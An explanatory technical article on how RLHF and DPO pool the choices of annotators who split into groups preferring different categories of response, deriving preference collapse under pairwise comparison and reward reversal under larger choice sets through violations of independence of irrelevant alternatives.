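# Perverse incentives in RLHF when annotators split into groups that prefer different categories of response

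## How RLHF turns many people's choices into one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People see two or more answers to the same prompt and say which one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each answer a score, and further training shifts the language model toward answers that score well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard is learned from examples because people recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write down what makes it good.

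RLHF gives each answer one score, although the many people who supply the judgements do not all want the same thing. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the simplest cases of disagreement, in which two groups of people each want a kind of answer that the other has no use for. The paper, presented at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, shows that standard training can reward answers at odds with what people prefer.

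### From sampled responses to a tuned policy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and researchers call this assignment a policy. RLHF starts from a base policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual one as a model that developers first train on a large body of text and then fine-tune on good answers written by people. These answers are expensive to collect, and for qualities like tone or politeness there is often no single right answer to demonstrate, so developers next ask people to compare responses.

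The responses annotators compare usually come from the base policy, which is also the starting point for training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure as drawing two answers to each prompt from this policy. Models write differently, and according to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, comparisons are a more robust guide when the responses come from a model closely related to the one being trained.

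An annotator, usually a person but sometimes a model, compares responses. The responses shown together in one question are called the choice set, which usually contains two. Lambert reports that an early interface at the AI company Anthropic let annotators rate their preference on an eight-point scale, but training used only which of the two responses they preferred. When annotators rank a longer list, developers often split the ranking into pairs. Human annotators are still part of the process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 mentions crowd workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection". Lambert writes that it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much comes from other models.

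From the recorded choices, developers fit the reward model, a function r that gives each response y a score r(y). (The score depends on the prompt too, but with one prompt in view the notation can leave it out.) The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring response a to response b is the logistic function of their difference in score:

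P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))]

Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference counts. Adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction, so a score means nothing on its own. For a choice set S of any size, the same assumption becomes the logit model, which is the form that Xu and colleagues work with:

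P(a chosen from S) = exp(r(a)) / [sum of exp(r(y)) over all y in S]

Fitting means finding the scores under which the recorded choices are least surprising. The measure of surprise is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = − [sum over all questions of ln P(chosen response, given its choice set)]

A choice adds 0.11 to the loss if the reward model gave it a 90% chance, and 2.30 if the model gave it a 10% chance. If three quarters of annotators choose a over b and the rest choose b, the loss is smallest when the predicted chance of a is exactly three quarters, which requires a's score to be ln 3, or about 1.10, higher than b's. The gap would be the same if every annotator chose a three times in four, so the scores don't distinguish firm disagreement between annotators from mild uncertainty that they all share.

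The last stage tunes the policy. If training chased the score alone, it could carry the model far from the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate, so developers subtract a penalty for departing from the base policy. Writing π₀ for the base policy, the tuned policy π is the one that maximises

(expected reward under π) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part, and the weight β sets the price of parting. The problem has an exact solution:

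π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective. With a little algebra it equals β ln Z minus β times the divergence of π from the policy in this formula. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π is that very policy.

Under this formula, training multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(lead/β). Suppose the base policy produces two responses equally often, and one leads by 1. At β = 1, the leader gets 73% of their combined probability. At β = 0.1, it gets 99.995%. The reward model is identical in both cases, but it dominates when β is small. Halpern and colleagues therefore warn that pooling errors that look minor in the scores can become large in the policy.

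Developers still run this stage in much the same way. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, used prompts from a public preference dataset in its RLHF stage but not the dataset's human labels. It scored the model's new responses with an off-the-shelf Bradley–Terry reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. The people whose choices trained that reward model had never seen the responses it scored.

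Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for π round, so that it expresses the reward through the policy:

r(y) = β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting what remains into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a cross-entropy loss in which the policy is the only unknown. Developers can then tune the language model directly on the recorded choices, without reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum in their setting too. The derivation only changes variables, so it works whether or not annotators choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and any errors caused by that assumption carry over to DPO.

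The equivalence between RLHF and DPO requires models flexible enough to represent the reward and the policy, and real models may not be. InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, paired a policy of 175 billion parameters with a reward model of 6 billion. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that two-stage RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better, when only the policy is too limited, and that DPO has the advantage when only the reward model is too limited. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which DPO, even with unlimited data and exact optimisation, lowers the expected reward below that of the base policy, because the result depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. These problems come from limited model capacity, but divided annotators cause trouble even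 when the models can represent any reward and any policy.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The formulas do not include who made each choice. The Bradley–Terry step implicitly assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism, as Liu and colleagues point out, and treats their conflicts as noise. Some researchers multiply the differences in score by a number for each annotator's reliability. A positive number can describe a careless annotator, but not two careful ones who want opposite things. Fitting the model to such annotators' choices still ranks the responses, roughly by average win rate (the chance that a response beats another drawn at random), but the scores do not show that the annotators disagreed.

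The logit model's second assumption, the one Xu and colleagues single out, is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the ratio of two responses' choice probabilities does not depend on which other responses are available. Dividing the formula for response a by the formula for response b shows this, because the sum over the choice set cancels and leaves exp(r(a) − r(b)). IIA is the best-known consequence of an axiom that R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959.

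Xu and colleagues show the difficulty with pets. Half of a population loves dogs and the other half loves cats. Offered the words "dog" and "cat", they split evenly, so the two words must have equal scores. Offered "cat" and "feline", they also split evenly, since the words mean the same animal. All three scores are then equal, and for a choice among all three words the logit model predicts 1/3 each. But the dog-lovers have no reason to move. They still say "dog", and the cat-lovers divide between their two words:

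| Word | Logit model | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| cat | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| feline | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The ratio of "dog" to "cat" choices has risen from 1:1 to 2:1, although nobody changed their mind about dogs or cats. Fitting the two-way choices requires equal scores for "dog" and "cat", but fitting the three-way choices requires "dog" to score ln 2 (about 0.69) higher. More data will not fix the prediction, because no single set of scores can meet both requirements.

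The logit model can match each person's choices in the example as closely as we like by giving a dog-lover a very high score for "dog" and a cat-lover the same very high score for "cat" and "feline". The failure comes from averaging across people, because a mixture of people who each satisfy IIA need not satisfy it.

Economists have long known this problem under other names. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) traces it to a counterexample by Debreu, known in transport research as "red bus / blue bus". Painting half of the buses blue will not make a commuter who is torn between the car and a red bus drive less. People's choice ratios shift when someone adds a near-duplicate like the blue bus, but also when the new option merely resembles an existing one or is a decoy that is plainly worse than one of them.

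These scores would give a forecaster inaccurate predictions, but RLHF also uses them as the target of training. If developers asked only the three-way question, the loss would be smallest when "dog" scored 0.69 higher than each of the other words. With a small enough β, the tuned policy would then almost always answer "dog", even though the population likes cats just as much. With unequal groups and larger choice sets, the same arithmetic can favor the smaller group's preference.

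A "perverse incentive" here is a reward that pushes the policy toward responses that people prefer less. A policy that always produces what a 60% majority prefers may be unfair to the other 40%, but its reward is not perverse in this sense, because it pushes the policy toward what more people prefer. The reward would be perverse if it pushed the policy toward what the 40% preferred, or toward something that neither group liked.

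### The dichotomy model

Xu and colleagues study a simplified form of this disagreement, which they call a dichotomy. In their example, some annotators want conservative political commentary and the others want liberal commentary. Every possible response belongs to exactly one of the two categories, and each annotator gets a reward of 1 from any response in their preferred category and 0 from any response in the other. An annotator who sees a choice set picks a response from their preferred category if there is one, and picks at random among responses they value equally. Two conservative pieces with different wording are therefore near-duplicates, like "cat" and "feline" in the earlier example, because every annotator values them equally.

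Real readers of political commentary also care about accuracy and style, and some would enjoy a good piece from the other side. Leaving all that out is a severe simplification, but a useful one. The model has no careless annotators or subtle trade-offs, so if training goes wrong, the cause is how it pools the annotators' choices.

In one of their simulations, 60% of annotators belong to group 1 and 40% to group 2. The base policy produces category 1 in 80% of its samples, and β is 1. A response from category 1 wins 60% of the votes against one from category 2, and its average reward across annotators is 0.6, compared with 0.4 for category 2. The base policy's samples are more skewed toward category 1 than the annotators' preferences are. Of all pairs drawn from it, 64% hold two responses from category 1 and 4% hold two from category 2. Annotators choose at random within these pairs, so only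 the remaining 32%, which hold one response from each category, provide information about the groups' preferences.

In their simulations, Xu and colleagues multiply the reward in the policy objective by the dataset size, N. This gives the same policy as leaving the reward unscaled and dividing β, the weight on the divergence penalty, by N, so more data weakens the penalty. If the reward model scores category 2 just 0.1 above category 1, then with β = 1 and no multiplier, the share of category 1 falls from 80% to about 78%. With the multiplier and 100 data points, the same scores give an effective β of 0.01, and the share falls to about 0.02%. So when the simulated policy changes as the data grow, part of the change comes from the weaker penalty and would appear even if the scores had been exact from the start.

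## When annotators compare two responses, the larger group takes nearly everything

In most RLHF questions, annotators compare two responses, and in this case the dichotomy model has a simple exact solution. If every response in category 1 gets the score r₁ and every response in category 2 gets the score r₂, only mixed pairs, with one response from each category, affect the gap between the scores.

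Let p be group 1's share of the annotators and g the gap r₁ − r₂. Every member of group 1 picks the category 1 response and every member of group 2 picks the other, so the average loss on a mixed pair is

−p ln σ(g) − (1 − p) ln[1 − σ(g)]

where σ(g) = 1/[1 + exp(−g)] is the predicted chance that an annotator picks category 1. The slope of this loss in g is σ(g) − p, which is zero when the prediction equals the vote share. Solving for the gap gives

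g = ln[p/(1 − p)]

With groups of 60% and 40%, the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

The base policy's mix of responses does not appear in this formula and only affects how many comparisons developers need. The share of mixed pairs falls from 32% when 80% of samples come from category 1 to 2% when 99% do. If 100 comparisons include 32 mixed pairs, category 2 will win more than half of those 32 votes by chance about 9% of the time, which gives the fitted gap the wrong sign. With 320 mixed pairs, the risk falls to about 0.01%.

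Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, give the general form of the result for pairs, in which the fitted scores reproduce the share of annotators who chose each response. This holds only if some set of scores can reproduce the votes. No scores could do so if 60% preferred a to b, 60% preferred b to c and 60% preferred c to a, but pairwise votes in the dichotomy model never form such a cycle. Li and colleagues call the result equivalent to majority voting, which is a little loose, because the scores still record a 60/40 split and only their order matches the majority's choice.

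They also prove that a single reward describes the smaller group less accurately than the larger one. When the groups are split 60/40, the reward model in effect predicts that every annotator has a 60% chance of choosing category 1. That is 40 percentage points too low for a member of group 1 and 60 points too high for a member of group 2. If group 1 grows to 90% of annotators, the errors become 10 and 90 points.

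### From a 60% majority to 99% of the output

The near-unanimity comes from the next stage, policy training, which multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(lead/β). All responses in a category have the same score, so the rule works for whole categories too:

new odds of category 1 = base odds × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

For a 60% majority, the multiplier is 1.5 at β = 1 and 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, at β = 0.1. The table works out category 1's share of the tuned policy's output:

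| Share in the base policy | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 60% | 98.3% |
| 20% | 27% | 94% |

With the weaker penalty, a modest majority gets almost all of the output, even if the base policy rarely produced what that majority prefers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same formula and puts the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. In the paper's example, an 80% majority gets 99.9999% of the output at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, even a 51% majority would get 98% if the base policy were evenly split.

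With the stronger penalty, the base policy can affect the output more than the annotators' preferences do. In the bottom row at β = 1, 60% of annotators want category 1, yet 73% of the output is category 2. The reward favors category 1, so it isn't perverse here, but it is too weak to overcome the base policy, which produces category 1 only 20% of the time. Category 1 reaches half of the output only when β falls to about 0.29. A developer who raises β to protect the smaller group therefore gets a mix closer to the base policy's, which need not resemble the annotators' split.

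These shares describe the exact optimum. Developers often stop training earlier, which leaves the policy's shares between their starting values and those in the table.

Xu and colleagues simulated the case in the top row at β = 1. When each question showed two responses, both standard RLHF and DPO produced category 1 consistently once the dataset was large enough. The table gives only 86% for these settings, but the simulation multiplies the reward by a number that grows with the dataset, which weakens the penalty. The multiplier also magnifies sampling errors. If 100 comparisons include 32 mixed pairs and category 1 wins only 15 of them, the fitted gap is −0.13, and multiplying it by 100 leaves category 1 with about 0.0015% of the output. The published curves average 100 runs, so at small dataset sizes they partly reflect how often category 1 won most of the sampled mixed pairs.

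The same paper tested pairwise comparisons on a real reward model, built on PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model from 2023. Each of 800 training questions asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize and offered a concise answer from GPT-3.5 and a more informative one from GPT-4. GPT-4 also played the annotators. 70% of the time, the researchers prompted it to choose as someone who wanted an informative answer, and otherwise as someone who wanted a concise one. It chose GPT-4's response about 70% of the time.

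On 1,000 test pairs, the trained reward model scored GPT-4's response higher almost every time, and its ranking matched the simulated annotators' choices on about 70% of pairs. A single score can hardly do better when 30% of those choices favor the other response. The 2023 models are long out of date, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on them.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, named the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse". They begin with annotators who split 51% to 49% between two responses. Without a penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward always gives the response that the 51% prefer, because that response has a higher reward, even if only slightly.

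Most of their argument concerns the base policy. Even if the reward model captures the votes perfectly, the tuned policy matches them only when β is 1 and the base policy produces the competing responses equally often (the 60% entry in the table). Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL penalty with related measures of divergence does not remove the base policy's influence.

To see how uneven base policies are, the researchers drew pairs of responses from two small Meta models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared the two probabilities in each pair. Very often one response had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more spread out. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible. A response's probability is a product with one factor for each token (a word or piece of a word), so any one long response is very unlikely.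 But this evidence concerns single responses. A category's share is the total probability of all its wordings, so a category of long answers can be common even though each exact answer is rare.

Researchers disagree about what causes the collapse. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to the goal of maximising expected reward, and argues that the penalty only counteracts it. The formula supports the second view, since weakening the penalty makes the collapse worse and removing it makes the collapse complete.

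Slocum and colleagues do have a narrower complaint that survives. The KL penalty bundles a bonus for varied output with a pull toward the base policy, and β sets the weight of both, so developers cannot get more of one without more of the other. Their alternative gives variety its own weight, α. With one response in each category, the odds become

new odds = (base odds)^(β/α) × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/α)

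Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one category, and the base model already produces that category 80% of the time. Setting α = 1 and β = 0.1 reduces its share of the output to about 63%, while the standard objective raises it to 86% or 99.6%, depending on β.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the collapse is the correct solution of the standard objective, so a better training algorithm would only reach it more reliably. They also observe that two responses with equal scores keep the relative odds they had in the base policy, at any β. In the dichotomy model, the tuned policy can therefore phrase category 1 in as many ways as before while category 2 nearly disappears. A developer who checked only for varied wording would miss the loss. Wording can collapse too, however, because real reward models seldom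 produce exact ties, and at β = 0.01 an accidental score gap of 0.1 between two near-duplicates multiplies their relative odds by about 22,000.

### Taking a majority vote before fitting

So far, each annotator's choice has entered the data separately. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems instead keep only the majority's choice for each pair and discard the split as noise. In the dichotomy model, this favours the larger group before policy training begins.

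Suppose developers draw a panel of annotators at random for each mixed pair and keep only the panel's verdict. A panel of three sides with category 1 if at least two of its members belong to group 1, which happens 65% of the time. The reward model then fits a 65% majority, although group 1 is still only 60% of the population. Larger panels exaggerate further:

| Annotators per pair | Verdicts for category 1 | Fitted gap | Category 1's share of output (base 80%, β = 1) |
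|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 | 86% |
| 3 | 65% | 0.61 | 88% |
| 5 | 68% | 0.77 | 90% |
| 11 | 75% | 1.12 | 92% |

Panels of three widen the gap by half, which has the same effect on the policy as cutting β by a third. With very large panels, practically every verdict goes to category 1, whether the majority is 51% or 99%. The loss then has no minimum, because a wider gap always fits the verdicts better, so the final scores depend on when developers stop training or how else they limit the scores.

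One clear advantage of majority voting is that a response that beats every other must come first. A reward model fitted to the majority verdicts ranks responses by how many head-to-head votes they win, which social choice theorists call the Copeland rule. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) explains that a reward model fitted to individual choices may not give the majority winner the highest score when annotators' preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Pairwise choices in the dichotomy model do follow Bradley–Terry, so category 1 comes first with either method, and majority voting only widens its lead.

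Developers can also keep the split as a "soft label". *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts the votes on each pair, with a tie as half a vote for each side, and trains on the resulting fraction. According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), soft labels can preserve valid disagreement and have improved predictions in several settings. But they offer limited protection when two groups are opposed. A soft label of 0.6 gives the same reward gap as the individual choices, 0.41, so it avoids the extra exaggeration from panels. At β = 0.1, that gap still raises the larger group's preferred category from 80% of the output to 99.6%.

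### What the larger group gains and the smaller group loses

One can read this result as the objective working as intended. If a share q of the output comes from category 1, the average approval across the population is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest when q is 1. Imagine 100 people who each ask for one response. A policy that always produces category 1 satisfies all 60 members of group 1 and none of the other 40. A policy that copies the 60/40 split satisfies 36 members of group 1 and 16 of group 2, or 52 people in all. Copying the split sounds fairer, but it disappoints 24 people in order to please 16.

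The case for concentrating on category 1 is even stronger if the annotators don't actually have different preferences. Suppose they all want the same thing but choose wrongly 40% of the time. The data could look identical, and favouring the majority's choice would correct the errors. Slocum and colleagues agree that some extra weight for the majority can help when disagreement is random noise. They note that raters disagree 37% of the time in the dataset they used, and that much of this may be noise.

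If the groups are real, the average hides a total loss for 40% of people. It also treats everyone's preference as equally strong, and some other rules accept a lower average to protect the smaller group. The range of responses a user can choose from matters too. If a member of group 2 asks for five responses, the chance of seeing at least one from category 2 is 92% when the policy copies the 60/40 split, but only 2% when category 1 has 99.6% of the output.

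Slocum and colleagues found a similar trade-off in mathematics, using a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hard problems in a set of school mathematics questions, their more varied model beat it by 10% when each model had 128 attempts. A model with only one try does better by concentrating on the most likely answer, but variety helps when someone can pick the best of many tries.

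It also matters whether the same people lose every time. If the groups re-form at random with each topic, a policy that always follows the majority gives each person what they want about 60% of the time. If membership is fixed, the policy always gives group 1 what it wants and never does so for group 2. The average approval is 60% in both cases, so they score the same on the training objective.

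## When annotators choose among three or more responses, the smaller group can win

In the dichotomy model, a reward learned from enough comparisons between two responses always favors the larger group. It may not when annotators pick the best of three or more. Xu and colleagues give an example with two responses from category 1 and one from category 2, again with groups of 60% and 40%. Members of group 1 like both category 1 responses equally and pick between them at random, so each gets 30% of the choices. Members of group 2 all pick the category 2 response, which gets 40%.

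The logit model can reproduce these percentages exactly, but only by giving the category 2 response the highest score. Annotators choose that response 4/3 as often as either of the others, so its score must be higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. This reward is perverse because it pushes the policy toward what only 40% of people want. If developers removed one of the category 1 responses, the same annotators would split 60/40 in favor of category 1, and its score would be higher by about 0.41.

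This resembles an election in which two similar candidates split the majority's votes and a third wins. The split happens here because the two category 1 responses take choices only from each other. The logit model cannot represent this because it assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

The same arithmetic works for any fixed choice set. Suppose it holds m responses from category 1 and n from category 2. The predicted chance that an annotator picks something from category 1 is m × exp(r₁) / [m × exp(r₁) + n × exp(r₂)], and the loss is smallest when this equals p, group 1's share of the annotators. Solving for the gap g = r₁ − r₂ gives

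g = ln[p/(1 − p)] − ln(m/n)

The first term is the gap that pairwise comparisons would give. The second term lowers category 1's score when that category supplies more of the responses. The gap is negative when category 1's share of the choice set, m/(m + n), is larger than p.

A chatbot usually gives its user one response, and a response from category 1 would please 60% of users. One could defend the reward as an accurate forecast, but only of what annotators choose when they see these three responses together. In that case, the response from category 2 is the most popular.

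A stronger objection is that people are rarely indifferent between two responses of the kind they like. Suppose a share s of group 1 prefers one of its two responses to the other. That response gets 0.6s of all choices, which beats group 2's 40% once s is above two thirds. So the smaller group wins only if the majority divides fairly evenly between its own two responses, as it would if they differed only in wording.

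### How large the majority has to be

In practice, the mix of responses varies from question to question, because developers draw the responses from the base policy. Let ζ be category 1's share of the base policy's output and k the number of responses in each choice set. As with pairs, only mixed sets, which contain both categories, affect the gap. The average share of category 1 responses in the mixed sets is

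F(ζ) = (ζ − ζ^k) / [1 − ζ^k − (1 − ζ)^k]

The numerator is category 1's share of all the responses shown, minus the part that comes from sets containing only category 1. The denominator is the chance that a set is mixed.

Xu and colleagues prove that if k is at least 3 and p is below F(ζ), category 2's share of the tuned policy's output approaches 100% as the dataset grows. Proposition 4 covers reward learning followed by policy training, and Proposition 5 covers DPO. They assume that the base policy produces all wordings within a category equally often, and that the reward model and the tuned policy also treat those wordings alike.

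We can derive the condition by starting with equal scores. The logit model then predicts that annotators will choose category 1 from mixed sets as often as it appears there, which is F(ζ) of the time, but they actually choose it p of the time. If p is below F(ζ), lowering category 1's score improves the fit. Because the loss has only one minimum, the scores that fit best must also put category 1 behind. By the same argument, category 1 leads whenever p is above F(ζ).

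For pairs, F is 1/2 regardless of the base policy, because every mixed pair contains one response from each category. F depends on the base policy when the sets are larger. In the next table, the base policy produces a category 1 response 80% of the time, and the two groups make up 60% and 40% of annotators. The last two columns come from the usual formula for the tuned policy, with β fixed.

| Responses per question | F(0.8) | Which category leads, and by how much | Category 2's share of output, β = 1 | Category 2's share of output, β = 0.1 |
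|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | Category 1 by 0.41 | 14% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0.60 | Tie | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.66 | Category 2 by 0.30 | 25% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.70 | Category 2 by 0.50 | 29% | 97% |

With the same annotators and base policy at β = 0.1, category 2 rises from almost none of the output to almost all of it when annotators choose among five responses per question instead of two.

The theorem's "100%" depends heavily on the multiplier that Xu and colleagues apply to the reward, which grows with the dataset until any lead outweighs the penalty. In the table, where β is fixed at 1 and there is no multiplier, questions with four responses raise category 2 only from 20% to 25%. The reward still favors the wrong category, but the penalty keeps most of the output unchanged. The theorem also gives a poor estimate of the lead's size. For sets of four, the bound in the proof guarantees category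 2 a lead of only about 0.04, while the actual lead is 0.30.

In their simulations with these groups and this base policy, choice sets larger than two led the policy to produce category 2 consistently. For sets of three, though, F simplifies to (1 + ζ)/3, which is exactly 0.6 here, so neither category should lead, and the theorem does not cover ties. In any one run, chance would give one category a small lead, and the growing multiplier would increase that lead until the category made up nearly all of the output.

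F always lies between 1/k and (k − 1)/k, because every mixed set has at least one response from each category. A majority therefore wins whatever the base policy produces if it exceeds (k − 1)/k of annotators, which is two thirds for sets of three, 75% for sets of four and 80% for sets of five. For very large sets, F approaches ζ, and category 1 loses whenever its share of the base policy's responses exceeds the share of annotators who prefer it.

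The risk is therefore greatest when the base policy already suits the majority. With a 60% majority and sets of three, the reward turns perverse when category 1 makes up more than 80% of the base policy's output. That threshold falls to 68% for sets of four and 64% for sets of five. When category 1 is rare, larger sets favor it. If the base policy produces it 20% of the time, F for sets of four is 0.34, so category 1 would lead even if just 35% of annotators wanted it.

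Repeating the process can partly correct the error if, in each round, developers draw new choice sets from the latest policy, fit a new reward model to them, and train with a penalty strong enough to keep the policy's change small. With sets of four, training lowers category 1's share when it is above 68% and raises it when it is below, so the share settles near that level. With very large sets it would settle near 60%, the annotators' own split, which repeated rounds of pairwise comparison would never produce. With a weak penalty, the policy would overshoot. One round at β = 0.1 takes category 1 from 80% of the output to 17%, and the next round would push it far back up.

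### The Oppenheimer experiment

Xu and colleagues also ran their Oppenheimer experiment with larger choice sets. Each training question offered three informative answers from GPT-4 and one concise answer from GPT-3.5, instead of one of each. The simulated annotators, the number of training questions and the pairwise test stayed the same. The researchers drew 100 answers from each model for training and validation and another 100 from each for testing, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

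The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer over the GPT-3.5 answer about 70% of the time, whether they saw one GPT-4 answer or three. This is evidence against IIA. Under IIA, each GPT-4 answer would have kept its 7:3 odds against the GPT-3.5 answer, so the three together would have had odds of 7:1 and been chosen 87.5% of the time. Instead, the two extra answers took almost all of their choices from the first GPT-4 answer, consistent with the assumption of the dichotomy model.

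The reward model's accuracy on the test pairs fell from about 70% to below 50%, and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher. The formula for a fixed choice set predicts this preference for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 supplied 75% of the answers but got only 70% of the choices, so its fitted reward minus that of GPT-3.5 is ln(7/3) − ln 3, or −0.25. The accuracy below 50% is also consistent with this preference. If the reward model scores the GPT-3.5 answer higher on a share f of the test pairs, its expected accuracy is 0.7 − 0.4f, which is below 50% when f is above 0.5.

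A developer who tested this reward model only on more questions with four answers might not notice the problem. In those questions, annotators choose the lone GPT-3.5 answer 30% of the time and each GPT-4 answer about 23% of the time, so guessing GPT-3.5 every time predicts their choices most accurately. The reversed ranking therefore has the highest accuracy on these questions, and the error shows up only when the developer tests the reward model on pairs.

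The paper's numerical illustration of IIA contains a slip. In the example, an annotator picks a concise answer over an informative one with probability 2/5, and the paper states that adding two more informative answers would raise that probability to 2/3 under IIA. It would actually fall to 2/11, because each of the three informative answers would keep its 3:2 advantage over the concise one. The slip doesn't affect the experiment or the theorems.

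The experiment demonstrates the effect more than it measures how often it happens. The researchers report results for one factual question and say, without giving figures, that other prompts behaved similarly. They chose the three-to-one mix themselves instead of drawing it from a base policy, and the result depends on a margin of five percentage points. With two GPT-4 answers against one from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 would have supplied 67% of the answers and taken 70% of the choices, and the ranking should have been correct. The researchers trained no policy on the reward model, and no human made any of the choices.

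There seems to be no direct replication with newer models or human annotators. The closest recent evidence concerns choices made by models. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* measured how adding options to a question changed the odds that Jev, a commercial model, would choose the correct answer over a rival. Jev violated IIA with every added option, and similar options partly substituted for each other.

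The reward model ranks the two kinds of answer in the wrong order only if annotators treat the GPT-4 answers as largely interchangeable. In the Oppenheimer questions, the GPT-4 answers get 70% of the choices if they are full substitutes for one another and 87.5% if they are not substitutes at all. The reversal requires a share below 75%, so substitution has to be at least about 70% complete.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) found a related reversal in a simulation. With only two options, the RLHF policy chose the majority's favorite almost every time. With a third option added, it gave nearly all its probability to the option the majority had rejected. The simulated population did not follow the dichotomy model, so the result supports the broader warning about added alternatives but does not test the threshold F.

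### Splitting choices and rankings into pairs

Xu and colleagues suggest that developers might fix this problem by converting each choice among several responses into several pairwise choices. They expect this to be more robust but warn that it may have other flaws. Whether it works depends on which pairs developers extract.

The obvious method pairs the chosen response with each rejected one. In the earlier example, responses a and b are from category 1 and c is from category 2. When a member of group 1 picks a, the pairs are "a beats b" and "a beats c". Only the second compares the two categories, so category 1 gets one win. When a member of group 2 picks c, the pairs are "c beats a" and "c beats b", so category 2 gets two wins. With 60 annotators in group 1 and 40 in group 2, category 1 gets 60 wins and category 2 gets 80. That is a ratio of 4/3 in favor of category 2, the same error that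 the pairs were supposed to remove.

The problem also occurs in larger sets. In a set with m responses from category 1 and n from category 2, each member of group 1 produces n wins for category 1, and each member of group 2 produces m wins for category 2. On average over choice sets from the base policy, category 1 gets more wins only if p is above F(ζ), the same threshold as before. Keeping only one randomly chosen rejected response does not change the threshold.

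This failure is easy to miss because the method is sound when the logit model holds. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024), a paper on choosing which products to offer customers, uses the method to estimate how often one item would beat another and proves bounds on the error. The proof assumes IIA, so the bounds aren't guaranteed when annotators violate it.

Full rankings work better, with each annotator ranking all three responses and ordering equally good ones at random. Each member of group 1 puts a and b above c, which gives category 1 two wins. Each member of group 2 puts c above a and b, which gives category 2 two wins. Per 100 annotators, category 1 gets 120 wins and category 2 gets 80, so the odds of category 2 against category 1 are 2/3, the same as in direct comparisons. This holds for any mix of responses, because whenever a pair contains one response from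 each category, annotators rank the one from their own category higher.

Training also gives 2/3 if annotators name only the best and worst responses instead of ranking them all, and the model is trained on that one pair. In a mixed set, the best response always comes from the category the annotator prefers, and the worst always comes from a different one.

Developers can also fit a full ranking without splitting it. The usual tool is the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response from the whole set, then the best of those that remain, and so on, and each pick follows the logit model. For three responses,

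P(a, then b, then c) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)) + exp(r(c))] × exp(r(b)) / [exp(r(b)) + exp(r(c))]

With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model. DPO also has a version for rankings. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that the unknown constant in DPO's reward formula cancels at every stage of the ranking, as it does for pairs.

In the three-response example, write x for exp(r₂ − r₁), the fitted odds of category 2 against category 1. The loss is smallest when

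1/(2 + x) + 0.6/(1 + x) = 0.4/x

which gives x = 1/2. Category 1 leads by ln 2, or 0.69. The sign is right, but the lead is larger than the 0.41 that direct comparisons give.

| What annotators provide | How developers fit it | Odds of category 2 against category 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two responses | Bradley–Terry | 2/3 |
| Best of three | Logit model | 4/3 |
| Best of three | Chosen against each rejected | 4/3 |
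| Best and worst of three | One pair | 2/3 |
| Full ranking of three | All pairs | 2/3 |
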